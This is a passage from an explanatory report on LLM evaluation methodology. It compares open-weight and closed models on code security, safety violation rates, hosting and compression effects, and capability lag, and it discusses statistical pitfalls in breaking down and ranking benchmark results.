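| Z.ai | Open-weight | 11 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Open-weight | 7 | −3.7 | not significant |

All five open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly with a single attempt, while Google did not. Among the newest flagships, closed models have both the narrowest gap (GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.13) and the widest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.28), with the five open-weight flagships in between. Gemini's gap is close to the 0.296 that Llama 4 Scout had with one attempt in the earlier study.

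Santos de Moura and colleagues count a family as improving if the change is significant for either number of attempts, which gives each family two chances to qualify. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by the 14 tests would lower it to about 0.0036. The improvements for OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax would remain significant, while those for Google, Qwen and Moonshot would not. Both groups include open-weight and closed families, so the stricter threshold still doesn't separate the two types.

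Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the two studies' disagreement about open-weight models mainly to the choice of families. Differences in measurement probably don't explain it, because the studies' results are close for OpenAI, the developer they share. With one attempt, the gap for OpenAI's models fell from 0.360 to 0.144 in the first study and from 0.30 to 0.13 in the second.

They also point out that Llama's path isn't unusual. Its gap appeared to widen with version 3.3 before narrowing again, and with 50 attempts the gaps for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot also widened at the middle stage. A study that stopped there would have found three more open-weight families getting worse. (In Qwen's case, the middle model was a coding specialist that didn't reason before answering, unlike the models before and after it.)

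Openness may still make a difference. With one attempt, the closed families narrowed the gap by 10.1 points on average and the open-weight families by 5.7. But OpenAI and Google differ so much that the closed average has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 1 point for the open-weight average, so the 4.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Closed models would have appeared to improve three times as fast as open-weight models if OpenAI had been the only closed family in the study, and half as fast if Google had been.

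The families also improved over very different lengths of time. MiniMax's 5.6 points took about five months and OpenAI's 17.5 points took 26, so MiniMax improved faster per month. The closed families started in 2024 with models that don't reason before answering and ended with models that do, while most of the open-weight families had reasoning models throughout. DeepSeek's models didn't reason in this test and still improved a good deal. Its first two flagships have the same number of parameters, and the gap with 50 attempts fell by 11.4 points between them, so neither reasoning nor size can explain that improvement.

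### The gap can hide an improvement

Google's result depends partly on how the studies define the gap. With one attempt, its flagship produced working programs 69% of the time at the first stage and 94% at the newest. The gap shrank only from about 31 points to 28. Dividing the gap by the share of working programs gives the share of those programs that are insecure:

Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.31 ÷ 0.69 = 45%

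Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.28 ÷ 0.94 = 30%

A working program from the newer model is therefore a third less likely to be insecure. The gap hardly changed because the model now writes many more working programs, and some of these are insecure. A model that never produced a working program would have a gap of 0. Santos de Moura and colleagues recognise this and report the two underlying rates next to the gap. In all seven families, the newest flagship was more likely than the first to produce a program that worked and was secure.

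A group of weak models can have narrow gaps without writing more secure programs, which affects any comparison of open-weight and closed models. GLM 4.7 Flash, a compact open-weight model from Z.ai, has almost the same gap as Z.ai's flagship, but only because it writes fewer working programs and fewer secure ones.

### Flagships and compact models

Compact models made up a large part of the open-weight group in the robot study, so it matters whether smaller models are less secure. *The Information Security Awareness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that smaller models consistently did worse than larger ones from the same family and that newer versions were not systematically better, though these results are now two years old.

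Santos de Moura and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They compared 11 compact models with the flagships of the same stage, at one attempt and at 50, for 22 comparisons in total. The difference in gap was not significant in 13 of them, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. With 50 attempts, the compact models from Google, OpenAI and Qwen all had significantly wider gaps at the first stage, but only OpenAI's did at the newest stage.

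The one exception is Gemini 3.7 Flash, a compact model whose gap with one attempt was 4.8 points narrower than that of the flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Google released Flash in August 2026, six months after Pro, so its gap may be narrower because it is newer rather than because it is compact.

With one attempt, the newest compact models from OpenAI and DeepSeek each had a gap about 6 points wider than that of the same company's flagship. This difference is larger than the improvement over three stages in four of the five open-weight families. Comparing compact open-weight models with closed flagships could therefore create a difference between the groups even if openness had no influence, or hide a real one.

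### The weakness that does follow openness

An average over 31 types of weakness could hide a few on which closed models are consistently better. Cannavale and colleagues thought they had found some, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. For this weakness, the rate of insecure programs fell to zero for GPT and Claude but stayed near 100% for Llama.

The division between open and closed models disappears when more families are included. OpenAI's flagships again reached zero and Google's improved substantially, but so did DeepSeek's and MiniMax's. Qwen stayed at the maximum and Moonshot got worse. Closed models did worse on some weaknesses. Among the newest models, for example, the three with the highest rates of integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit, are all closed.

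Only one of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined in detail, CWE-347, separates the two groups in favour of closed models. CWE-347 is the failure to verify a cryptographic signature properly. In a typical task, a login token carries a signature that proves where it came from. Secure code checks the signature and accepts only a particular signing algorithm. The insecure programs check the signature with the right key but accept several algorithms. Every closed line of models improved on this weakness, and no open-weight line improved by a comparable amount.

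This may be a real difference, but it is also about what one would expect from chance. If openness made no difference and the seven families improved in a random order, the two closed families would take the top two places for any given weakness with a probability of 1 in 21. Across 16 independent weaknesses, the chance of this happening at least once is

1 − (20/21)^16 = 54%

Several of the weaknesses also depend on only one or two tasks. The programming language matters far more for this weakness. Across all 32 models, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C had it, compared with 4% in Python, where the standard tool requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token.

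### What would isolate an effect of openness

Publishing a model's parameters doesn't change how the model responds to a prompt. Any effect of openness on these scores must come from what developers do differently when they plan to publish, such as building smaller models or spending less on safety training. To find out whether developers train open-weight models less carefully, an evaluator needs to compare models that are alike in other respects.

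The open-weight and closed models being compared should at least match in size, release date and tier. The main obstacle is that the sizes of closed models are undisclosed. Capability benchmark scores could substitute for size, since anyone with access to a closed model can measure them. An evaluator could pair each open-weight model with a closed one of similar ability, which would often be several months older, and compare their violation rates. Repeating the comparison with models paired by release date would show how much the result depends on whether ability or date is held constant.

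A comparison within one company also removes differences between developers. In the robot study, Google's closed Gemini models had an average violation rate of 28.0%, and its open-weight Gemma models averaged 64.4%. This 36-point gap is nearly as wide as the gap between all closed and all open-weight models, so differences between companies can't be the full explanation. But one Gemma 3 model has only 1 billion parameters, and it was among the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. It would be fairer to compare the largest Gemma 4 model with a compact Gemini model from the same months. Another fairer comparison would be between OpenAI's open-weight models and GPT-5 mini, which all date from August 2025.

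Each side also needs several families. Suppose that, after matching, families still differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. However many models each family has, the standard error of the difference between the groups can't be lower than

10 × √(1 ÷ closed families + 1 ÷ open-weight families)

With three closed families and four open-weight ones, the standard error of the difference is 7.6 points, so a study would probably miss a true difference of 10 points. Ten families on each side would reduce the standard error to 4.5 points. However, few companies develop leading closed models, and a study with only five closed families could never get below 4.5 points, even if it tested every open-weight family. Comparing closed and open-weight models from the same developer avoids this limit because it cancels out whatever a company's models have in common.

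## Are open-weight and closed models tested on equal terms?

Scores for open-weight and closed models may measure different things even when an evaluator matches the models by size, date and developer. Evaluators usually access a closed model through a commercial service, which may run separate filters that check requests and responses. They often run an open-weight model without filters, so a difference in scores may reflect the closed model's filters as well as the models themselves.

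### A system against a bare model

A filter can change which model looks safer. Suppose a closed model responds unsafely to 40% of harmful requests, and its provider's filter stops 60% of those responses before they reach the user:

measured violation rate = 40% × (1 − 0.6) = 16%

An open-weight model with a violation rate of 30% and no filter looks almost twice as bad as the filtered closed model, although the open-weight model itself is safer. The filter also increases over-refusal. If the closed model refuses 5% of harmless requests by itself and the filter blocks 4% of the rest, users see a refusal rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%.

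Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking Agent Backbones* that closed models generally made more secure agents than open-weight ones. They caution that the closed models' scores typically reflect extra safeguards added by the provider, which the open-weight models' scores don't include. Provider filters, where active, could also explain part of the closed models' lead in other studies, such as SciHazard and DeepSight.

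The system score is right for someone who will use the closed model through the same service. But a company that deploys an open-weight model can add filters too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and monitoring. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model without filters, or both with the filters a typical customer would have.

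Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) took the first approach in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. They gave three open-weight and three closed models the same 600 prompts from two public safety benchmarks, with content filters disabled. GPT-5 then rated every prompt and response from 0 (safe) to 3 for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. A response counted as harmful if it scored 1 or more in any category.

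| Model | Type | Harmful responses, all prompts | Harmful prompts only | Safe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 8.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 11.5% | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 14.3% | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 15.5% | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 20.2% | 27.0% | 14.0% |

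Across all prompts, the closed models averaged 14.2% and the open-weight models 12.6%, but the closed models had the lower median, at 11.5% compared with 14.3%. Grok 4 was significantly worse than each of the other five, and without it the closed average falls to about 11%. The 1.6-point difference between the means has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the study provides no evidence that either group is safer.

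The ratings are also doubtful. When GPT-5 graded responses that people had labelled, only 23% of its harm labels agreed with theirs, and it missed about half of the harm they found. Some of the responses it marked as violent were accurate answers to questions about history. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the results as showing directions rather than exact rates.

The study also does not show how much difference filters make, because it never tested the models with filters on. Measuring the difference would require running each closed model twice on the same prompts, once as customers receive it and once without filters.

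### The same model on different hosts

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so customers may encounter the same model in many versions. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 11 hosts. The test was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 questions, and each host's model took it 32 times. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores and an update five days later:

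| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |
| Google Vertex | not shown | 83.3% |

Parasail's shortfall is a single question, but the larger shortfalls need an explanation. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of the high effort Artificial Analysis had requested. Fixing this raised Azure's score by 13 points. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which Willison thinks helps explain its low score, although the company advertised that they "retain original accuracy". He found no explanation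 for Amazon's result.

The first-round average is 85% across the 11 hosts, or 90% without CompactifAI. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do when it runs properly, and an evaluator who used Azure that week would have considerably understated its ability.

Hosting errors are probably a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model runs the service or chooses who does. Willison points out that most developers of open-weight models leave compression and format conversion to others. OpenAI has since published a test that hosts can use to check their installation of gpt-oss. Evaluators could run such a test before the benchmark, especially when they use an outside host to keep their questions from the model's developer.

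### Compressed versions can change answers without changing the score

Compression often means quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Developers usually support it with a comparison of average accuracy before and after, but that comparison can miss most of the change:

change in accuracy = share of items newly right − share of items newly wrong

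items changed = share of items newly right + share of items newly wrong

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one benchmark task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, which had 198 items, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, so accuracy stayed the same although about a third of the results changed.

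Compression can preserve accuracy without preserving consistency. That may not matter to someone who only needs a certain number of right answers, but it matters to a company that has tested its most important questions on the original model and then switches to a compressed copy.

Results changed less for newer compressed models. In the older part of Singh's collection, mostly community versions of models from 2023, a median of 13.7% of items changed and accuracy changed by a median of 2.6 points. In one company's versions of Llama 3.1, the medians were 4.8% and 0.9 points. The collection isn't a random sample, because it depends on which models people chose to submit to a leaderboard and on one company's tests of its own products. It describes the public evidence, and Singh doesn't claim that it shows how compression works in general.

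Singh also compressed Qwen 2.5 7B with two different methods and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but 17.7% of items were right in one version and wrong in the other. To show that two versions differ by no more than a chosen margin, an evaluator needs roughly

items needed = (2.487 × √(share of items changed) ÷ margin)²

if their true accuracies are equal. The 2.487 comes from accepting a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the versions equivalent and wanting an 80% chance of success when they are. For a margin of 2 points, this gives 2.487² × 0.177 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,730 items. A test of 1,000 problems was therefore too small to show that the two methods are interchangeable. Which method came first could also depend on the sample of text used to tune the compression: in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark that Singh tested,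 a different sample reversed the order.

Another way to check a compressed copy is to compare its word choices with the original's. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the difference between two models can be measured as

total variation = ½ × Σ |original probability − compressed probability|

If the original gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the copy gives them 55% and 45%, the total variation is 5%. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The most likely token typically changed at a share of positions about equal to the average total variation, so an average of 5% means it changed at about one position in twenty. A changed token doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong, so this measures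 how closely a copy matches the original and is only weak evidence of how good the copy is.

An open-weight model's score applies to the copy the evaluator tested, at its level of compression and with its host's software and settings, while a closed model's score applies to what a service returned during the test. Scores also depend on how the marking program picks out the final answer. Singh raised one unchanged model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only that step.

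### What can change after the test

Even a fair test describes an open-weight model only as its developer released it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones, for example through further training, and that developers are less able to monitor how people use them. The release is also irreversible, because taking the files off a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. If the developer later fixes a flaw, users don't have to install the new version.

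The 8.0% violation rate for gpt-oss-120b in Hu and colleagues' study, the lowest of the six models, is therefore weak evidence of how a deliberately altered copy would behave. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Unlike a violation rate, this kind of test measures what a model could do for somebody who has defeated its safeguards.

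*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning. It adds that evaluators seldom do this and that nobody knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that developers can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively by removing harmful material from the training data than by adding defences after training, though removing it may weaken some useful abilities.

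Closed models can change after a test as well. A provider can send a fix to every user at once, which helps safety, but it can also change a model or its filters without telling anyone. An old score may then describe a service that no longer exists. Some providers give each version a dated name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, but the filters around it may still change. With an open-weight model, an evaluator who keeps the files and records the settings can repeat the test years later.

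Some closed models also allow fine-tuning through the developer's service, and a closed model's weights could be stolen, though there was no known confirmed public case as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Open-weight and closed models therefore differ in how easily people can alter them and whether anyone can stop those people, and average scores on the released versions don't reflect that difference.

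### Comparing the best with the best

If determined users can remove a model's safeguards, the harm they can do depends largely on how capable the model is. Studies of this question usually compare the strongest open-weight model with the strongest closed one, rather than comparing group averages. They express the difference as a lag, which is the time open-weight models take to reach a level closed models have already reached.

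In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the average time since that date. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher, rather than statistically tie. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

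In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer ones, which gives a lag of four to seven months. Newer estimates on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page are at the upper end of this range.

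| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures aren't fully comparable, because AISI appears to count from the release of the matching closed model, while Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the open-weight model would still have matched the best closed models. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Closed models didn't clearly pass K2.6's score until November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so the lag is eight months by the first method and five by the second.

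It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four in 2026, while AISI's fell from a range of 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models.

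An open-weight model can be only months behind closed models and still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the lag of four to seven months that AISI found, because closed models improved quickly in that time. In April 2026 alone, two of them made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded.

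A short lag at the top is also compatible with a large gap between averages. Suppose an evaluator tests three closed and four open-weight models:

| | Scores | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 154, 157, 160 | 160 | 157 |
| Open-weight | 103, 125, 140, 152 | 152 | 130 |
| Gap | | 8 | 27 |

If the best closed model scored 152 four months ago, the lag is four months, even though the means are 27 points apart. Adding a small open-weight model that scores 100 would widen the gap between the means to 33 points and leave the lag unchanged. Epoch AI's real list is similar. K2.6 is about 8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), but the open-weight models also include Llama 2 13B at 105.3 and Baichuan 7B at 89.8, both from 2023.

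Regulators worried about misuse can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly how long after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model it will appear in an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw after release.

Comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one makes less sense for violation rates than for capability. People who want the most capable model will look for the highest score, but somebody who wants help with a harmful task has no reason to choose the model that refuses most often.

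## How finely should results be broken down?

A table with one row per model still shows averages, because each score combines results from different hazards, contexts and wordings. Splitting the scores can show where a model fails, but each split leaves fewer items in each group, and differences between very small groups are mostly due to chance.

### Hazards, contexts and wordings

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used his company's own evaluation tool to give commercial models adversarial prompts from ten domains. On average, 73.2% of responses were safe, and the models ranged from 52.4% (Command R) to 86.2% (Claude Haiku 3.5). The domains differed much more, as four of the ten show:

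| Domain | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

No model led in all ten domains. Claude Haiku 3.5, the best overall, gave safe responses to fewer than half the privacy prompts, while Command R, the worst overall, scored 90.9% on misinformation.

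The published averages and standard deviations are enough to split the variance among the 200 scores (20 models in ten domains). Differences between domains account for 64% of it and differences between models for 15%. The remaining 21% reflects both chance and individual models' strengths and weaknesses in particular domains.

This split also affects the comparison of the models' averages. Contreras found a significant difference among the 20 models as a whole (p = 0.04) but not between any two of them, and attributed this to having only ten domain scores per model. The choice of test also contributed, because it treated the difference between easy and hard domains as noise even though every model was tested on the same ten. Removing the domain averages first lowers the noise variance from 635 to 166 squared points and the smallest detectable gap from about 41 points to about 21. By this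 rough calculation, each of the top six models scored significantly higher than each of the bottom three.

Some problems appear only when results are split a second time. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* trained three open-weight models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. Only half the questions contain enough information for a definite answer. One of the others asks which of two preschool teachers is good but describes neither, so the right answer is that nobody can tell.

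Accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models. But when the researchers separated the two halves, accuracy on the questions without enough information had fallen for physical appearance in all three models. It had also fallen significantly for sexual orientation and disability in Llama 3.1 8B. Improvements on the other half had hidden these declines. Mistral 7B, for instance, gained an average of 26.4 points on questions with enough information and only 2.8 points on the rest. (Part of its gain came from giving answers in the required format more often.)

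Model rankings can also depend on how the items are worded. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using the original wording and up to eight types of equivalent rewording. One type reverses a comparison, so that "√x ≥ 0" becomes "0 ≤ √x", and another replaces a term with its definition. Across the 28 pairs of rewording types, the rank correlation between the models' rankings ranged from 0.06, almost no relation, to 0.84.

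Much of this variation may be noise. Thomas and Thomas warn that the most extreme reversals involve their two smallest groups, which have 24 and 26 items. Their main example is even less reliable. In the first set of 50 theorems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reversed comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, while GPT-4o failed more of the definitions (10% to Sonnet's 6%). On a larger set that included those 50 theorems, Sonnet failed only 8.3% of the reversed comparisons, or 2 of 24. Two failures among 12 items would give the earlier 16.7%, so Sonnet's apparent weakness is probably due to two answers. GPT-4o's apparent weakness on definitions is probably also a difference of two answers, since 10% and 6% of about 50 items are five failures and three.

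A few faulty items can also distort a small group's score. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 rewordings of another type and found that seven had turned a true one-way claim ("if") into a false two-way one ("exactly when"). The benchmark marked models wrong when they correctly rejected these statements.

One difference did remain when they combined all the types and left out the faulty items. Of the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 41.9% in at least one rewording, compared with 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. The gap was still 32 points on the larger set.

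### HARMONY: one number for an uneven score

A full breakdown can run to dozens of rows. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose reporting a single number, HARMONY, alongside a model's average. It measures how evenly the model's performance is spread across a benchmark's subsets.

The calculation has four steps. The first is to divide the benchmark into subsets. Uzunoğlu and colleagues group the items on which a model makes similar predictions, but any fixed division also works. They then measure how close each subset's accuracy is to the model's overall accuracy:

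closeness = exp(−((subset accuracy − overall accuracy) ÷ b)²)

Here b is 1.48 times the median distance of the subset scores from their own median, or 2 percentage points if that is larger. The third step gives each subset a weight:

p = share of items × closeness ÷ (sum of share × closeness over all subsets)

Finally, for k subsets,

HARMONY = −Σ p log p ÷ log k

The result is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if one subset has nearly all the weight. In these invented examples, the model always averages 80% over four subsets:

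| Subset scores | Shares of items | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | equal | 1.00 |
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 |
| 94, 92, 90, 44 | equal | 0.03 |
| 60, 60, 100, 100 | equal | 1.00 |

HARMONY flags the third model, whose average hides one very weak subset. It misses the fourth model, whose score is not close to 80% on any subset, because all four subsets are equally far from the average and so get equal weights. The second model's average equals its score on every subset, yet it loses points only because one subset is so large. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as a complement to the breakdown, and these examples suggest it would be a poor replacement.

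They calculated HARMONY for 36 open-weight models on 19 benchmarks, then removed near-duplicate items to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. Part of this difference could be because they removed a larger share of items from benchmarks with lower HARMONY. Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families.

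### What each split costs

The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n independent items is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At an accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Items | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 30 | ±14.3 points |

The domains in Contreras's study have only 20 to 25 prompts each. GPT-4.1's lowest domain score was 31.8% (7 safe responses out of 22) and Grok 3's was 40.9% (9 out of 22), a difference of only two responses.

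Small subsets can also make the overall score less precise if every subset has the same weight. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* gives an example of a score that is the plain average of two tests. The smaller test, GSM8K, had 8.6% of the items but accounted for about 91% of the sampling variance.

More subsets also mean more comparisons. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent subsets at the 5% level, the expected number of false differences is

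20 × 0.05 = 1

and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here means requiring p < 0.0025. It keeps the chance of any false difference below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect.

The bias study needs such a correction. It measured nine attributes other than gender in each of three models, which makes 27 comparisons on the questions without enough information. Dividing 0.05 by 27 gives a significance threshold of about 0.0019. The declines for physical appearance meet it (p < 0.001). The decline for disability does not, and the decline for sexual orientation may not, because the paper's main text reports only p < 0.01.

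Two subsets may also have similar results even if only one result is significant. The decline for sexual orientation was significant only in Llama, but that doesn't establish that Llama declined more than the other two models. To show this, the researchers would have to test the difference between the declines. If the subsets are the same size and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error 1.4 times that of each decline, so measuring it equally well takes about twice as many items.

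### Five thousand questions from 118 rules

These margins assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain dozens of questions derived from the same source. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel et al., 2026) turned 118 expert rules about industrial equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Each rule links a set of sensor readings to the actions a technician should consider. In 5,180 of the questions, an average of about 44 per rule, the model must select the most relevant action.

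A model that recognises a rule tends to get most of its questions right. De Silva and colleagues put the correlation between questions from the same rule at 0.896. By the same arithmetic that reduces forty related models to about nine, the 5,180 questions are worth

5,180 ÷ (1 + (44 − 1) × 0.896) ≈ 130

independent ones.

That may be too pessimistic. De Silva and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals from one average per rule, and these were 3.2 times as wide as intervals that treat every question as independent. Intervals that wide would be expected from about 500 independent questions (5,180 ÷ 3.2²).

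The benchmark can't separate the leading models, whether the results are analyzed by rule or by question. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% across the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.0% and GPT-5.4 73.8%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. A significance test comparing the top two models gave p = 0.51 when it was based on rules and p = 0.15 when it treated all the questions as independent.

Breaking the results down by equipment type makes this problem worse. The rules cover 16 types, and a type with five rules would have about 220 questions, but its score would mostly reflect how many of those five rules the model recognised.

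### The best of many tries

The top score in a ranking is partly luck, and luck plays a larger part when the ranking is based on fewer items. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this effect, known as the winner's curse, by drawing thousands of smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each. It measures how far the winner's score on each sample exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark, then scales the average excess down to match the full number of tasks.

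The paper applies this to LiveBench results for 81 models, both pooled and split into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Estimated excess of the top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 318 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Language | 140 | 1.9 points | 4 |
| Coding | 128 | 1.1 points | 2 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 3.9 points | 19 |

The pooled ranking has a clear leader, but in instruction following, 19 models have overlapping ranges of plausible ranks. There is therefore very little support for calling any one of them "best at following instructions."

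Larger tests also have this problem when the top scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the paper lowers the top score from 79.2% to 78.3% and puts 13 of 173 entries in the leading tier. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

The correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. A developer can also test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* cites evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before one release. If k variants are equally good and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the best one's score will on average be too high by

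excess = (expected maximum of k standard normal values) × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

If a developer tests 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 500 items, the standard error of each score is 1.8 points. The highest of 27 independent scores is expected to be about 2.0 standard errors above the true accuracy. Publishing only that score would therefore overstate accuracy by about 3.6 points if the variants' errors were independent, but by only 1.1 points if their correlation were 0.9, because near-copies get similar scores.

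Outsiders don't know how many hidden variants there are or how strongly they are correlated, so the paper calculates how many variants a published lead could withstand at each possible correlation. Most leads are too small for the calculation to matter. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 lacked statistical support even before correcting for hidden variants.

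### Partial pooling

An evaluator with small subgroups doesn't have to choose between publishing noisy scores and hiding them in an average. Partial pooling moves each subgroup's score towards the value one would expect from the rest of the data, and moves the noisiest scores furthest:

pooled estimate = B × own score + (1 − B) × expected score

B = real variance ÷ (real variance + sampling variance)

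Real variance is how much the subgroups truly differ from their expected scores. An evaluator can estimate it by taking the observed variance and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce.

Contreras's results can serve as an example. The expected score for a model in a domain is

model's average + domain's average − overall average

The observed variance around these expected scores is 166 squared points. With 20 to 25 prompts per domain, sampling error accounts for at most about 60 of that, which leaves at least 106. So B is about 106 ÷ 166, or 0.64.

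| | Own score | Expected score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, privacy | 45.5% | 37.3% | 42.5% |
| Command R, misinformation | 90.9% | 74.9% | 85.1% |

Command R still does far better on misinformation than its average suggests, but the pooled estimate treats some of its 90.9% as luck.

The method assumes that subgroups vary around their expected scores in a regular, roughly bell-shaped way. This is why it can hide a real outlier. Suppose that a model scores about 80% in most languages, with a standard deviation of 5 points between languages, but gets only 15 of 30 items right in one of them. The sampling standard error is 7.3 points, so B is 25 ÷ (25 + 53), or 0.32, and the pooled estimate is

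0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 80 = 70%

If the model really fails half the time in that language, the pooled estimate makes a serious problem look mild. The evaluator should also publish the raw score and check for scores that are too extreme for the assumed distribution. Here the raw score is 3.4 standard deviations below the average, even after allowing for both kinds of variation, which is a good reason to test more items in that language before pooling.

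### Mixed-effects models and two kinds of accuracy

Adding and subtracting averages can produce impossible values. For Claude Haiku 3.5 on misinformation, the expected score would be 108.7%. Mixed-effects models avoid this by working with log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which always convert back to a probability between 0 and 1. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + model + subgroup + item

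The regression estimates all the terms together and shrinks the subgroup and item terms towards zero. It can also include a term for each combination of model and subgroup, which a breakdown by model requires.

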